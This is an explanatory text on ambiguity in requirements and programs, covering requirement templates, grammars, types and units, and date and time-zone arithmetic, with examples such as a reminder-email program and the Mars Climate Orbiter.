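Outside the internet standards, writers of US requirements documents often reserve "shall" for what the system has to do and "will" for facts about its surroundings, according to Kamsties and colleagues. Under this convention, their example "The doors shall never open unless the lift is at the floor" is a rule for the software to enforce, while the same sentence with "will" describes a mechanical lock.

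A convention about wording helps only if both the writer and the reader know it. Berry and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "I only saw one movie today". By the strict rules of English, the speaker saw the film but didn't hear it, while most people understand that the speaker saw just one. Two people understand each other if both know the rule or neither does, but misunderstand each other if only one does. To prevent this, RFCs include a standard paragraph near the beginning that refers readers to the keyword definitions.

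### Sentence templates

A writer can use every key word correctly and still arrange a sentence badly. In 2009, Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, published a set of sentence templates that they had developed at Rolls-Royce for engine control systems. Each requirement starts with any preconditions, then gives the event that triggers it, the name of the system, the word "shall" and the response. A keyword at the beginning indicates when the requirement applies. The reminder program could have requirements of all five types:

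| Keyword | The requirement applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | always | The reminder system shall keep a record of every email. |
| While | as long as a state lasts | While a customer disputes an invoice, the reminder system shall send no email about that invoice. |
| When | at an event | When a customer pays an invoice, the reminder system shall mark the invoice as paid. |
| If … then | after something unwanted | If the mail server is down, then the reminder system shall try again after ten minutes. |
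| Where | only in versions with some feature | Where the reminder system includes text messaging, the reminder system shall offer customers a choice of text or email. |

In the manager's request, the choice between "when" and "while" affects how many emails the customer gets. "When an invoice becomes overdue, the reminder system shall email the customer" calls for one email. "While an invoice is overdue, the reminder system shall email the customer every morning" calls for many. *Knowledge-Assisted Reasoning of Model-Augmented System Requirements with Event Calculus* (2021), which describes a notation that extends EARS, finds that EARS helps more through the discussion its keywords prompt than through its syntax. Someone choosing between "when" and "while", for example, has to ask which one the manager meant.

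Suppose the manager adds a vague sentence to the request: "The system should deal with failed emails promptly." An EARS version might be:

> If the mail server rejects an email to a customer, then the reminder system shall alert the accounts team promptly.

To fill in the template, somebody had to decide what counts as a failure and what "deal with" means. But the template still allows "promptly", which could mean within five minutes or by the end of the day. It also doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether a rejected email counts towards the ban on emailing anyone twice. If it counts, a customer whose address was mistyped may never get a reminder.

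The original request fits the templates too: "When it is nine in the morning, the reminder system shall email each customer who has an overdue invoice. The reminder system shall not email any customer twice." This version still has all twelve readings. *Automated SysML-Based Verification of Discipline-Specific Models* (2026) mentions that EARS has no separate place for constraints. The second sentence shows this limitation, since it puts a limit on what the system does in the same slot as an action.

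Mavin and colleagues tested EARS by rewriting part of a European regulation on aircraft engines. The original 36 requirements became 47, and their average length fell from 36.9 words to 25.6. The rewrite eliminated five of the eight kinds of problem the researchers had counted in the original, including complexity and untestable statements, and made ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness less common. But the sample was small, and the researchers adjusted the templates to fit the text as they went.

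Some of their rewrites also show the templates' limits. One, "The Engine Control System shall not cause unacceptable thrust or power oscillations", doesn't specify which oscillations are unacceptable. Another covers every change of control mode, while the original clause covered only changes that result from a fault. The specialists on the project may have wanted this wider rule, but the template didn't require them to notice the change.

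*Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 133 studies of restricted forms of natural language such as EARS. Most of the approaches had no validation or only small demonstrations, and few had found users. EARS has been more widely adopted than most. EARS18 (2018), a workshop about the method, reports that many companies and universities have adopted it. Some AI coding tools now use it too.

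### Grammars and the dangling else

EARS fixes the order of clauses but leaves everything inside them to English. A programming language has a grammar, a set of rules that covers the whole text down to the last symbol. ALGOL 60, the language in which Peter Naur wrote his line-breaking program, was the first whose designers described it in Backus-Naur form, according to HOPL's *ALGOL 60*. These lines are from the *Revised Report on the Algorithmic Language Algol 60*, which appeared in 1963 with Naur as its editor:

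```
<logical value> ::= true | false
<operator> ::= <arithmetic operator> | <relational operator> |
        <logical operator> | <sequential operator>
<sequential operator> ::= goto | if | then | else | for | do
```

The sign `::=` means "is" and the vertical bar means "or". A name in angle brackets is a category, and any other symbol is one that the programmer types. So `else` is a sequential operator, which is a kind of operator.

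A rule can also use the category it defines, and this is how a grammar fixes grouping. Take a small rule for subtraction:

```
<difference> ::= <number> | <difference> - <number>
```

Under this rule, 10 - 4 - 3 can only mean (10 - 4) - 3, which is 3. The rule excludes the other grouping, 10 - (4 - 3), which would give 9, because only a single number may follow a minus sign. English has no such rule for "show the weather for the next 24 hours", so readers have to guess which grouping is meant.

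A careless grammar can allow two groupings. The best-known case is the "dangling else", which arises when a language lets programmers put one "if" directly inside another:

```
if overdue then if has_email then send_email else post_letter
```

The `else` could belong to either `if`. The two groupings, or parses, treat customers very differently:

| Customer | `else` belongs to `if has_email` | `else` belongs to `if overdue` |
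|---|---|---|
| Overdue, has an email address | email | email |
| Overdue, has no email address | letter | nothing |
| Not overdue | nothing | letter |

Under the right-hand parse, the company posts reminders to everyone who has paid on time. A programmer who tested only overdue customers with email addresses would see no difference between the two parses.

Languages settle this in several ways. ALGOL 60 doesn't allow an `if` directly after `then`, so the programmer has to enclose the inner one between `begin` and `end`. The original 1960 grammar still had a loophole, because a loop could follow `then` and the loop could contain an unfinished `if`. The revised grammar closed it by making loops a category of their own, as in this line from Control Data Corporation's *CDC Algol-60 Version 5 Reference Manual* (1979):

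```
<statement> ::= <unconditional statement> | <conditional statement> | <for statement>
```

C and Java attach an `else` to the nearest `if` that lacks one. Ada requires `end if` after every conditional, and Python uses indentation. Each rule allows only one parse, but people can still misread the program. C ignores indentation, so a programmer can line up an `else` under the outer `if` and not notice that it belongs to the inner one.

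### What the grammar left to prose

A grammar determines how symbols group, but not what the groups do. The ALGOL 60 report used English to explain that. The rule for `true` and `false` is followed by the sentence "The logical values have a fixed obvious meaning." That is reasonable for those two values, but other parts of the language were less obvious. The report even relied partly on English to define the form of programs, as Waite found when turning it into a specification that a computer could run.

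De Beer (2006), in *Succession*, describes the efforts to repair the report. Within weeks of its publication in May 1960, Naur proposed four small improvements to the other authors. Only six replied, and they didn't agree with each other. A meeting in Rome in 1962 produced the revised report but left five problems open.

One of these problems was side effects, which occur when a function changes something as well as returning a result. Suppose x is 1, and a function f sets x to 5 and returns 10. If the computer reads x before it runs f, then x + f is 1 + 10 = 11. If it runs f first, the sum is 5 + 10 = 15. The grammar gives x + f only one parse, which doesn't determine the order.

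Another ambiguity concerned `own` variables, which keep their values from one use of a piece of code to the next. If a procedure calls itself, the two runs might share one such variable or have one each. In *A Contribution to the Development of ALGOL*, Wirth and Hoare removed `own` variables from their proposed successor because of such ambiguities.

In 1965 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published a list of ten ambiguities and twelve corrections, and he returned to the subject in *The remaining trouble spots in ALGOL 60* (Knuth, 1967). Two years later, a program submitted to a journal turned out to depend on an ambiguity he hadn't mentioned. Ten ambiguities is a small number for a whole programming language, but the readers of the ALGOL report were experts who had to build working systems from it, and after nine years they were still finding places where it could mean two things. As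 de Beer notes, programmers couldn't count on every feature working the same way on every system.

COBOL, a business language of the same period, borrows English words but follows its own rules. Its designers wanted programs that managers could read, so a programmer can write `MULTIPLY PRICE BY QUANTITY`. The computer stores the answer in `QUANTITY`. If the price is 5 and the quantity is 3, this statement changes the quantity to 15, which few managers would expect from reading it.

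Conditions can mislead in the same way. Suppose the reminder program contains this line:

```
IF INVOICE-STATUS NOT = "PAID" OR "CANCELLED"
```

In English, this describes invoices that are neither paid nor cancelled. COBOL's rules expand it to "the status is not PAID, or the status is not CANCELLED", which is true of every invoice because no status can be both. Customers who have already paid will get reminders too. The line is unambiguous in COBOL, but a reader who doesn't know the language's rules may assume the English meaning and see no reason to check.

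### Variables in place of pronouns

In English, people refer back to things with pronouns, phrases such as "the roads" and sometimes just the word "not". In a cash machine example from Kamsties and colleagues, the first sentence has the user enter a PIN if the machine accepts the card, and the next is "If not, the card is rejected."

This becomes ambiguous when another condition comes before it. Suppose the description of the machine starts with "If the machine has cash". "If not" could then mean either that the machine didn't accept the card or that it has no cash. On the second reading, an empty machine rejects good cards.

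In a programming language, the programmer must write down what `not` applies to. If `accepted` records whether the machine accepted the card and `has_cash` records whether the machine has cash, the programmer must write either `if not accepted` or `if not has_cash`. These names are variables, which stand for values.

Connecting a name to what it stands for is called binding, and the part of the program where the connection holds is the name's scope. This piece of the reminder program binds two variables:

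```
for each customer c:
    for each overdue invoice i of c:
        email c about i
```

The outer loop binds `c` to one customer at a time, and the scope of `c` is everything indented beneath that loop. The scope of `i` is only the last line. Readers don't have to work out who `c` is from context, as they would with "them". Kamsties and colleagues describe a similar problem with "The product shall show the roads predicted to freeze", in a document that has already mentioned more than one set of roads. If each set had a name, the writer would have to specify which set the product should show.

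Almost half of the pronouns that Ezzini and colleagues examined were ambiguous, so using variable names instead could prevent many misunderstandings. A programmer can still choose the wrong name, and writing `if not has_cash` when they mean `if not accepted` produces a program that runs but does the wrong thing. However, anyone who reads the line can see which condition it tests.

### The order of "all" and "a"

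Variables also make it possible to separate the two meanings of "All sections have a hallway". Let $s$ stand for a section and $h$ for a hallway, and let $\text{Has}(s,h)$ mean that section $s$ has hallway $h$. The symbol $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there is at least one". The sentence can then be either of these:

$$\forall s\ \exists h:\ \text{Has}(s,h) \qquad\qquad \exists h\ \forall s:\ \text{Has}(s,h)$$

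The formula on the left means that every section has a hallway. Because $h$ is chosen after $s$, the hallway can differ from section to section. In the formula on the right, $h$ is chosen first, so the same hallway must serve every section.

If section A of a building has hallway 1, B has hallway 2 and C has hallway 3, the building satisfies the formula on the left but not the one on the right, since no single hallway serves all three sections. If all three sections share hallway 1 instead, the building satisfies both.

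An architect who wants a separate hallway for each section therefore needs more than the formula on the left, because it also accepts a building with one shared hallway. The missing rule is that no two sections have the same hallway:

$$\forall s\ \forall t\ \forall h:\ \big(\text{Has}(s,h) \land \text{Has}(t,h)\big) \Rightarrow s = t.$$

In words, if sections $s$ and $t$ both have hallway $h$, then $s$ and $t$ are the same section. English speakers tend to include this rule in "each section has a hallway" without noticing. Anyone who compares the formula with a few sample buildings will find that the rule is missing.

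### "Twice" with variables

The three formulas for "twice" in the previous section also depend on their variables. With $c$ still standing for a customer, $i$ for an invoice and $d$ for a day, they differ in which variables come before "at most one":

| Reading | With variables | What the program must check before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Once a day | For every customer $c$ and every day $d$, send $c$ at most one email on $d$. | Has $c$ had an email on $d$? |
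| Once per invoice | For every invoice $i$, send at most one email about $i$. | Has anyone had an email about $i$? |
| Once ever | For every customer $c$, send $c$ at most one email. | Has $c$ ever had an email? |

If the writer deletes the day from the once-a-day rule, the count no longer restarts each morning, so the rule becomes the once-ever rule. The right-hand column shows that the choice of reading also affects how the programmer stores the data. A program that records only the date of each customer's last email can't enforce the once-per-invoice rule.

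The rule doesn't specify what its variables range over. Suppose one person runs two small firms, each with its own account, and both accounts use the same mailbox. Under the once-a-day rule, this person can get two emails on the same morning if $c$ stands for an account, but only one if it stands for a mailbox. The manager wrote "anyone", which suggests a person, but the company's database may list only accounts. To settle this, the programmer has to give $c$ a type, a label that fixes which values it may have.

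## Types and units

In the reminder program, a programmer can write `c: Account` or `c: Mailbox` to settle what the variable $c$ stands for. The word after the colon is the type. A type checker, a program that examines other programs, can then find places where a mailbox is required but the code supplies an account.

### What a type checker does

The function below adds a late fee to an invoice. It adapts an example from *To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017). It is written in TypeScript, which adds types to the web language JavaScript.

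```
function totalDue(invoice: number, fee: number) {
  return invoice + fee;
}
totalDue(30, "5");
```

In the expression `30 + "5"`, the quotation marks make "5" a string, or piece of text. Without types, JavaScript turns the 30 into text as well and joins the two, so a customer who owes 35 euros gets a reminder for 305 euros.

The checker reads the program without running it. It records from the first line that `totalDue` takes two numbers. The sum of two numbers is a number, so the function returns a number. At the last line, the checker compares each supplied value with its declared type. The 30 is a number, but "5" is a string, so the checker reports an error. It checks every call this way, including calls that no test reaches.

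The call `totalDue(30, -500)` passes type checking because -500 is also a number. Similarly, Kell (2014) points out in *In Search of Types* that programmers don't count dividing by zero as a type error, although the result is undefined. Zero has the same type as any other integer. A rule that excludes it is a precondition, which programmers usually state and check by means other than types.

### From storage to operations

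Types began as a way to choose how a computer stored a number. According to the timeline *Programming with types*, a FORTRAN variable in 1956 had one of two "modes", fixed-point or floating-point, and nobody yet called these types. The mode determined which arithmetic instructions the computer used. Kell argues that FORTRAN's designers wanted to relieve programmers of an error-prone chore, not to prove programs free of mistakes. The word "type" became common in programming in the early 1960s.

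In 1974, Barbara Liskov's language CLU introduced abstract data types, which hide how the computer stores a value. Liskov and her co-author Stephen Zilles defined such a type by the operations available on it. For example, the reminder program could have a type `SentLog` with two operations, one that records an email about an invoice and one that checks for such a record. The type has no operation for deleting a record, so nobody can cause a second email that way, though a programmer can still cause one by forgetting to check the log before sending.

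In *Against a universal definition of 'type'*, Petricek (2015) argues that no single definition covers everything people now call a type. One common view, which he traces to the computer scientist Tony Hoare in the early 1970s, is that a type is a set of values. On that view, one can count how many functions a type allows.

### Counting the functions

The type `Bool` has two values, true and false. A function from `Bool` to `Bool` must give one of two results for each of two inputs, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities:

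| Function | Result for true | Result for false |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unchanged | true | false |
| Negate | false | true |
| Always true | true | true |
| Always false | false | false |

A total function returns a result for every input. There are $n^m$ total functions from a type with $m$ values to a type with $n$ values. Programs that are written differently but behave the same way count as one function.

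A single function of type "for any type $a$, from $a$ to $a$" has to work on truth values, numbers, customers and types that nobody has invented yet. Only one total function can do this, the one that returns its input unchanged. Negation won't work, because it isn't defined for customers. The function can't construct a new value either, because it has no information about what the values of $a$ are.

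Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, shows how to derive a theorem about a function from its type alone. If $f$ has the type above and $g$ is any function from a type $A$ to a type $B$, then for every $x$ in $A$

$$g(f(x)) = f(g(x)).$$

It therefore makes no difference whether $f$ comes before or after $g$. To see why only one function remains, let $A$ be a type with a single value $u$, and let $g$ turn $u$ into some value $v$ of $B$. Then $f(u) = u$, because $A$ contains nothing else, and so

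$$f(v) = f(g(u)) = g(f(u)) = g(u) = v.$$

Since $v$ could be any value of any type, $f$ returns everything unchanged.

The type of a function from lists of $a$ to lists of $a$, for any $a$, allows more behaviors. The function can reorder the list, drop entries or repeat them. Given a list of email addresses, it can't return an address that wasn't in the original list, but it can return the same address twice, which the manager wanted to avoid.

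These results hold only if the function has no operations it can apply to the values it receives. Wadler shows that the theorem fails if a language has a built-in equality test for all types, and that unrestricted recursion weakens it. Java lets a function check at run time whether its input is a string and, if so, return a different string. In such a language, the type "from $a$ to $a$" is good evidence of what a function does, but it doesn't prove it.

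The type "integer to integer" settles very little. A common kind of integer has $2^{32}$ values, so the number of total functions is

$$\left(2^{32}\right)^{2^{32}} = 2^{2^{37}},$$

a number with about 41 billion digits. They include doubling, squaring and always returning 7. A requester who wants a number doubled has ruled out a result in the form of text and hardly anything else.

### Units and the Mars Climate Orbiter

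A number can have the right type and the wrong unit. In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, after such a mistake. During the nine-month flight, the spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to remove momentum from its flywheels. Each firing also pushed it slightly off its path. Software on the ground recorded the size of each push in a file that navigators used to work out where the spacecraft was heading.

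According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for this file required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so a push of 10 pound-seconds (44.5 newton-seconds) entered the navigators' model as 10 newton-seconds. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected, and the errors accumulated. The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. An hour before arrival, their estimate was down to 110 kilometres. A later calculation with the correct units gave 57 kilometres, below the minimum of 80 kilometres that the spacecraft could survive.

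The specification was clear about the unit, and the ground software didn't follow it. In most programming languages, a programmer can store either quantity as the plain number 10, which leaves a checker nothing to compare. With a separate type for each unit, the mistake becomes a type error:

```
function addToTrajectory(push: NewtonSeconds)

firing: PoundSeconds = 10
addToTrajectory(firing)                     // rejected
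addToTrajectory(toNewtonSeconds(firing))    // accepted, as 44.5
```

However, the orbiter's data passed between two programs in a file, so checking each program separately would not have revealed the mismatch. The file would have needed a unit beside each number, and the navigators' software would have had to check the unit before accepting it. Even this fails if somebody labels a figure in pound-seconds as newton-seconds, so the programmers would have had to attach the correct unit when the thruster data first entered their software and let the checker enforce conversions from there on.

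A unit type would probably have saved the spacecraft, but several other changes could have too. NASA lists eight contributing causes, including inadequate training and too few navigators. The navigators noticed a problem with the data within about a week of first using the files in April. They discussed it by email instead of filing a formal problem report, and nobody found the cause before the spacecraft reached Mars.

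Amounts on invoices also need units. If a customer owes 100 euros and 100 dollars, a program that stores both as plain numbers may add them and bill the customer for 200 without a meaningful currency.

### Missing values

The manager's request takes for granted that every customer has an email address. Where an address is missing, many programs store a special value called null. In TypeScript's strict mode, a programmer has to declare this possibility by giving the address the type `string | null`, meaning text or nothing. A function that sends email needs a `string`, so the checker rejects `send(c.email)` until the code deals with both cases:

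```
if (c.email === null) {
  postLetter(c);
} else {
  send(c.email);
}
```

The programmer now has to decide what happens to a customer without an address, but the checker doesn't restrict that decision. It would accept an empty first branch, which skips the customer, or one that posts a letter. If those are the two plausible choices, the manager's request has 24 readings instead of 12. The optional type hasn't removed the ambiguity, but it has alerted the programmer, who can ask the manager.

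### How many mistakes a checker catches

Gao and colleagues estimated how often types would have prevented real bugs. They took a random sample of 400 bugs that developers had fixed in public JavaScript projects. For each bug, they took the code from just before the fix, added types by hand around the faulty lines and ran two checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. Each checker reported an error for 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. TypeScript could detect 22 of its 60 only because a new version had added strict checking for null.

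The sample excludes mistakes that programmers caught before sharing their code, which is where a checker may help most. But the researchers knew from each fix where to add types, while a team without that knowledge might have had to add them everywhere. Of the bugs that neither checker could detect, 78% were errors in implementing the specification. A programmer who misunderstands a requirement will usually write types that fit the misunderstanding, so the checker will find no conflict.

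Comparisons between whole projects have given less consistent results. A 2022 comparison, also titled *To Type or Not to Type*, found that bug fixes made up 20.6% of the recorded changes in TypeScript projects and 12.6% in JavaScript ones. This is weak evidence against types, because the projects may differ in other ways, such as how carefully their developers record fixes. Tang, Alimadadi and Sumner (2026), in *From Logic to Toolchains*, found fewer type errors in TypeScript projects than earlier researchers had found in JavaScript, but more trouble with the tools that build the program.

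*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) looked at code that AI models wrote for a single project. With one model, 41.7% of the changes to TypeScript code were fixes, compared with 48.4% for Python, which doesn't require types. With a weaker model, the figures were 63.3% and 86.8%. Both differences favour types, but neither is statistically significant on its own.

### Type checking while a model writes

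A language model writes code one token, or short piece of text, at a time. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that examines each token before it is added to the program. If the program could no longer be completed without type errors, the checker rejects the token and the model has to supply another. In one case, a model had written `parseInt(num`, although `parseInt` needs a string and `num` is a number. Without the checker, the model's next step would have left the mistake in place, but with it the model continued with `.toString()`, which converts the number to a string.

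In tests with six models, 94% of the errors that stopped TypeScript programs from compiling were type errors. The method reduced compilation errors by more than half. But when the models wrote programs from a description, the share that passed all the tests rose by only 3.5% in relative terms. For the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, the share rose from 79.6% to 81.8% on one set of problems. Most of that model's programs compiled without the method, and 6 of the 21 that it had to rewrite to make them compile still gave wrong answers.

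Mündler and colleagues used the checker only on programs that had failed to compile without it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) used it on every program, and the results got worse. On the same set of problems, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% without the checker and 72.3% with it.

This happens because the checker covers only part of TypeScript and rejects some valid programs. In one example, a model's program called a function `isPalindrome` that it defined further down, which TypeScript allows. The checker blocked the name, so the model used the existing function `isNaN`, which tests for something else, and the resulting program was well-typed but wrong. Checking each token did improve the results when Biagiola and colleagues tried a simpler language, used for configuration files, with a checker that accepted every valid text.

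A coding agent can also run an ordinary compiler on its finished program and try again if there are errors. Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, gave 16 models 699 tasks in C, with up to five attempts at each. Access to the compiler raised the share of programs that compiled by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The programs were about as similar to the reference solutions as those written without the compiler, but the researchers didn't test whether the programs gave the right answers. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) did use tests, and only 7.8% of programs with mismatched parameter types passed them all after the model had received feedback.

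### Well-typed and wrong

The main function of the reminder program could have this type:

```
remindersFor: (customers, invoices, day) → list of emails
```

A program that emails each customer at most once a day has this type, as do one that sends a single email per invoice and one that returns an empty list every morning. A more detailed type would exclude some of these programs, but only after somebody had decided what the manager meant. The word "nine" is easier to deal with. If the program's type for times includes a time zone, the checker will reject nine o'clock without one, and the programmer will have to choose between the company's time zone and the customer's.

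## Time: durations, dates and time zones

A requirement can give a number with the right unit and still be ambiguous if the quantity it limits keeps changing. Parnas, Asmis and Madey, whom Kamsties and colleagues cite, discuss a tank whose pumps must shut off "if the water level remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Berry and colleagues saw only one meaning in this requirement.

Waves keep the water moving, so the level takes many values in four seconds, and the programmer has to decide what to compare with 100 metres. Kamsties and colleagues list four candidates: the mean, the median, the root mean square (the square root of the average squared level) and the minimum. Suppose the level averages 102 metres, and a wave lifts it 5 metres above that and drops it 5 metres below once every 2 seconds. After $t$ seconds, the level in metres is

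$$h(t) = 102 + 5\sin(\pi t).$$

Four seconds cover exactly two waves, which gives these results:

| What the program compares with 100 m | Value over 4 seconds | Pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 102 m | shut off |
| Median | 102 m | shut off |
| Root mean square | $\sqrt{102^2 + 5^2/2} \approx 102.06$ m | shut off |
| Minimum | 97 m | keep running |

A program that uses the minimum never shuts off the pumps, although the peaks reach 107 metres. The level drops below 100 metres for about 0.7 seconds in each wave, so it never stays above that mark for longer than about 1.3 seconds.

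The software engineers assumed the minimum without saying so. Their interpretation fits the English best, since "remains above" suggests that the level never drops below the limit, but it is the most dangerous of the four. In many other branches of engineering, the root mean square would be the standard interpretation.

The other three interpretations don't always agree either. If the level is 99 metres for three seconds and 107 metres for one, the mean is 101 but the median is 99. The requirement also doesn't specify how often to measure the level. A program that checks the gauge every 2 seconds measures the regular wave at the same height each time, so it could record a steady 107 metres or a steady 97.

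Four seconds last equally long in Madrid and New York, but a manager who asks for reminder emails "every morning at nine" has specified a clock time, and clocks differ between places and change during the year.

### Instants, local times and zones

An instant is a single moment, the same for everybody on Earth. Programs usually express instants in UTC (Coordinated Universal Time), the standard from which countries set their clocks. A local date and time, such as 09:00 on 7 March 2026, is what a calendar and a wall clock show. It doesn't identify an instant without a place. An offset is the difference between local time and UTC at one instant, such as -05:00 in New York in winter. A time zone is the set of rules for a region's offset, including its clock changes. A duration is a length of time with no fixed start, such as 4 seconds or one month.

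People often confuse offsets with time zones. Sharma and Bormann (2024), in *Date and Time on the Internet*, describe a time zone as a function that takes an instant and returns an offset. If $z(t)$ is the offset at instant $t$, the local time is

$$L = t + z(t).$$

Each instant therefore has exactly one local time in a given zone. To convert a local time $L$ back to an instant, a program has to solve the equation for $t$, and there may be no solution or more than one.

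New York had both problems in 2026. Its offset was -5 hours until 07:00 UTC on 8 March, then -4 hours until 06:00 UTC on 1 November, and -5 hours again after that. Trying both offsets for two local times gives:

| Local time in New York | With offset -4 | With offset -5 | Matching instants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:30 on 8 March | 06:30 UTC, when the offset was still -5 | 07:30 UTC, when the offset was already -4 | none |
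| 01:30 on 1 November | 05:30 UTC, when the offset was -4 | 06:30 UTC, when the offset was -5 | two |

On 8 March the clocks jumped from 02:00 to 03:00, so 02:30 never happened. In November they went back from 02:00 to 01:00, so 01:30 happened twice. If a specification requires a backup "every night at 02:30", one programmer's version may skip the backup on 8 March while another's runs it at 03:30. Perhaps neither programmer chose that behaviour deliberately. According to *Ten Python datetime pitfalls, and what libraries are (not) doing about it*, Python's standard library silently accepts non-existent times and picks one interpretation of ambiguous ones.

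### A day is not always 24 hours

Clock changes also separate "24 hours later" from "the same time tomorrow":

| Start in New York, 2026 | 24 hours later | Same time tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 on 7 March | 10:00 on 8 March | 09:00 on 8 March, after 23 hours |
| 09:00 on 31 October | 08:00 on 1 November | 09:00 on 1 November, after 25 hours |

Suppose a programmer in New York starts the reminder program at 9 a.m. one day in January and has it wait 24 hours between mailings. From 8 March until the end of October, customers get their reminders at 10 a.m.

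The ban on emailing anyone "twice" can go wrong in the same way. A programmer who takes it to mean twice in a day might check that the customer has had no email in the last 24 hours. At nine on 8 March, only 23 hours have passed since the previous reminder, so the program skips every customer in New York. Checking whether the customer has already had an email on that date avoids the problem.

Europe and the United States change their clocks on different Sundays, so the time difference between Madrid and New York isn't constant. It is normally six hours, but in 2026 it was five for three weeks in March and one week in the autumn. During those weeks, an email sent at nine in the morning in Madrid reached New York at four instead of three.

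### Months and deadlines

"One month after 31 January" is ambiguous because months have different lengths and there is no 31 February. In 2026 it could mean 28 February, if the program rounds down to the last valid date, or 1 March, if it rounds up. It could also mean 2 March, because some European legislation treats a month as 30 days.

Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux (2024), in *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law*, give a formal definition of this kind of ambiguity. A calculation $e$ that starts from a valid date is ambiguous exactly when the two ways of rounding give different dates:

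$$\text{round}_{\downarrow}(e) \neq \text{round}_{\uparrow}(e).$$

The general definition of ambiguity doesn't specify which readings are plausible. For date rounding there are only two, rounding up and rounding down, so a program can search for cases where they give different results. Monat and colleagues built such a program and used it to find several ambiguities in software that calculates French housing benefits. This narrower definition doesn't cover the question of whether a month means 30 days, because that involves no rounding.

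Large sums can depend on how software adds years to 29 February. Under US tax law, a widow or widower who sells the couple's home "not later than 2 years after the date of death" may exclude up to 500,000 dollars of the gain from tax instead of 250,000. Suppose the death was on 29 February 2024 and the sale on 1 March 2026. Java's date library, java.time, adds two years to 29 February and gets 28 February, which makes the sale a day late. The `date` command in Coreutils, a standard set of Unix tools, gets 1 March, which makes the sale on time. Python's standard library has no function for adding months, so the programmer must choose a rule or find another library.

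Legislators sometimes specify how to round. French civil procedure, for example, rounds deadlines down. But these rules often apply to only one branch of law, so a programmer can't assume the same rounding is right everywhere.

Rounding down to the last day of a shorter month also loses the original day. One month after 31 January 2026 becomes 28 February, and a month after that is 28 March, but adding two months to 31 January in a single step gives 31 March. A company that computes each monthly due date from the previous one will therefore permanently move a customer from the 31st to the 28th. A programmer given "payment is due every month" could easily write that version or one that counts from the original date.

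Ordinary tests can miss such differences. Cui, Tiwari and Padhye (2026), in *DateSAT*, asked whether two functions written by ChatGPT were equivalent. Both check whether an event falls within 18 months of a starting date. One counts the whole months that have passed, and the other adds 18 months to the start and checks that the event comes before the result. The functions agreed on 10,000 random pairs of dates, but they disagree when the start is 31 March 2025 and the event is 30 September 2026. The first counts only 17 whole months, because 30 is less than 31, and accepts the event. The second rounds 31 September down to the 30th and rejects the event because it isn't before that date. Cui and colleagues' tool, which solves equations about dates, found a case where the functions disagree in 0.023 seconds.

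Deadlines can also leave unclear whether the first and last days count. If an invoice dated 1 June is payable within 30 days, the last day is 30 June if 1 June counts as the first day, and 1 July if it doesn't. If the invoice is payable "by 1 July", a customer who pays on that date is on time only if the deadline includes that day. The deadline also needs a time zone, because midnight in Madrid is usually six in the evening in New York. The manager could avoid these questions by writing "An invoice is overdue if the company has not received payment before 00:00 on 2 July, Madrid time."

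Another US tax rule avoids the need for rounding by setting its deadline on the 15th, a day that every month has. A company that buys another must make a certain election by the 15th day of the ninth month beginning after the month of the acquisition. After an acquisition on 21 December 2024, the first such month is January and the ninth is September, so the deadline is 15 September 2025. The date that starts the count can still cause confusion. Cui and colleagues asked several AI models whether a company could make the election 500 days after its first purchase of shares. Two smaller models answered no because they counted from that purchase. The right answer, which stronger models gave, is yes, because the count starts at the acquisition, which can come up to a year later.

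### When a government changes the clocks

Programmers often store every time in UTC to avoid trouble with time zones. This works well for past events. If the reminder program records that it sent an email at 14:00 UTC on 7 March, that record stays correct even if a country later changes its time zone laws.

Storing only the UTC time can fail for future events. Suppose a patient in Vancouver booked a dentist's appointment in January 2026 for 10:00 on 15 December. Vancouver's winter offset was -8 hours, so the booking program stored the time only as 18:00 UTC. In March, British Columbia moved to a permanent offset of -7 hours, as IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) records. When the program converts 18:00 UTC back to local time with the new offset, it gets 11:00, so a patient who relies on its reminder will arrive an hour late.

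If the program had stored "10:00 on 15 December, Vancouver", it could have recalculated the instant under the new rule. For a video call between Vancouver and London, the specification also has to name the city where the local time stays fixed. A call at 09:00 in Vancouver would have been at 17:00 in London under the old rule but is at 16:00 under the new one, so the local time has to change in one of the two cities.

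Such changes are not rare. IANA (2026) reports permanent offsets for Alberta and Morocco in the same year, with the Northwest Territories likely to follow. New York could be affected too, since the US House of Representatives has passed a bill to make daylight saving time permanent. PBS News' *Senate is skeptical about making daylight saving time permanent despite Trump's pressure* (2026) reported that the Senate was unlikely to act on it in 2026. A month later, Political Wire's *Renewed Push to Make Daylight Savings Time Permanent* (2026) noted that one senator had called for a vote before Christmas. If the bill became law, nine o'clock on a winter morning in New York would be 13:00 UTC instead of 14:00, so a programmer can't know today which instant to store for that hour several years away.

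### What standards and libraries make explicit

RFC 3339, an internet standard, defines a format for timestamps that includes the offset. RFC 9557, which Sharma and Bormann wrote, allows a time zone after it. The dentist's appointment could take any of these forms:

```
2026-12-15T10:00:00-08:00
2026-12-15T10:00:00-08:00[America/Vancouver]
2026-12-15T10:00:00-08:00[!America/Vancouver]
```

The first form identifies an instant, but a program can't use it to work out "the same time tomorrow", because the offset might change overnight. The second adds the zone's name, so a program can do that calculation and can also detect that -08:00 no longer matches Vancouver's rules, though it may ignore the mismatch. The exclamation mark in the third requires the program to handle the mismatch, for example by rejecting the timestamp or asking the user.

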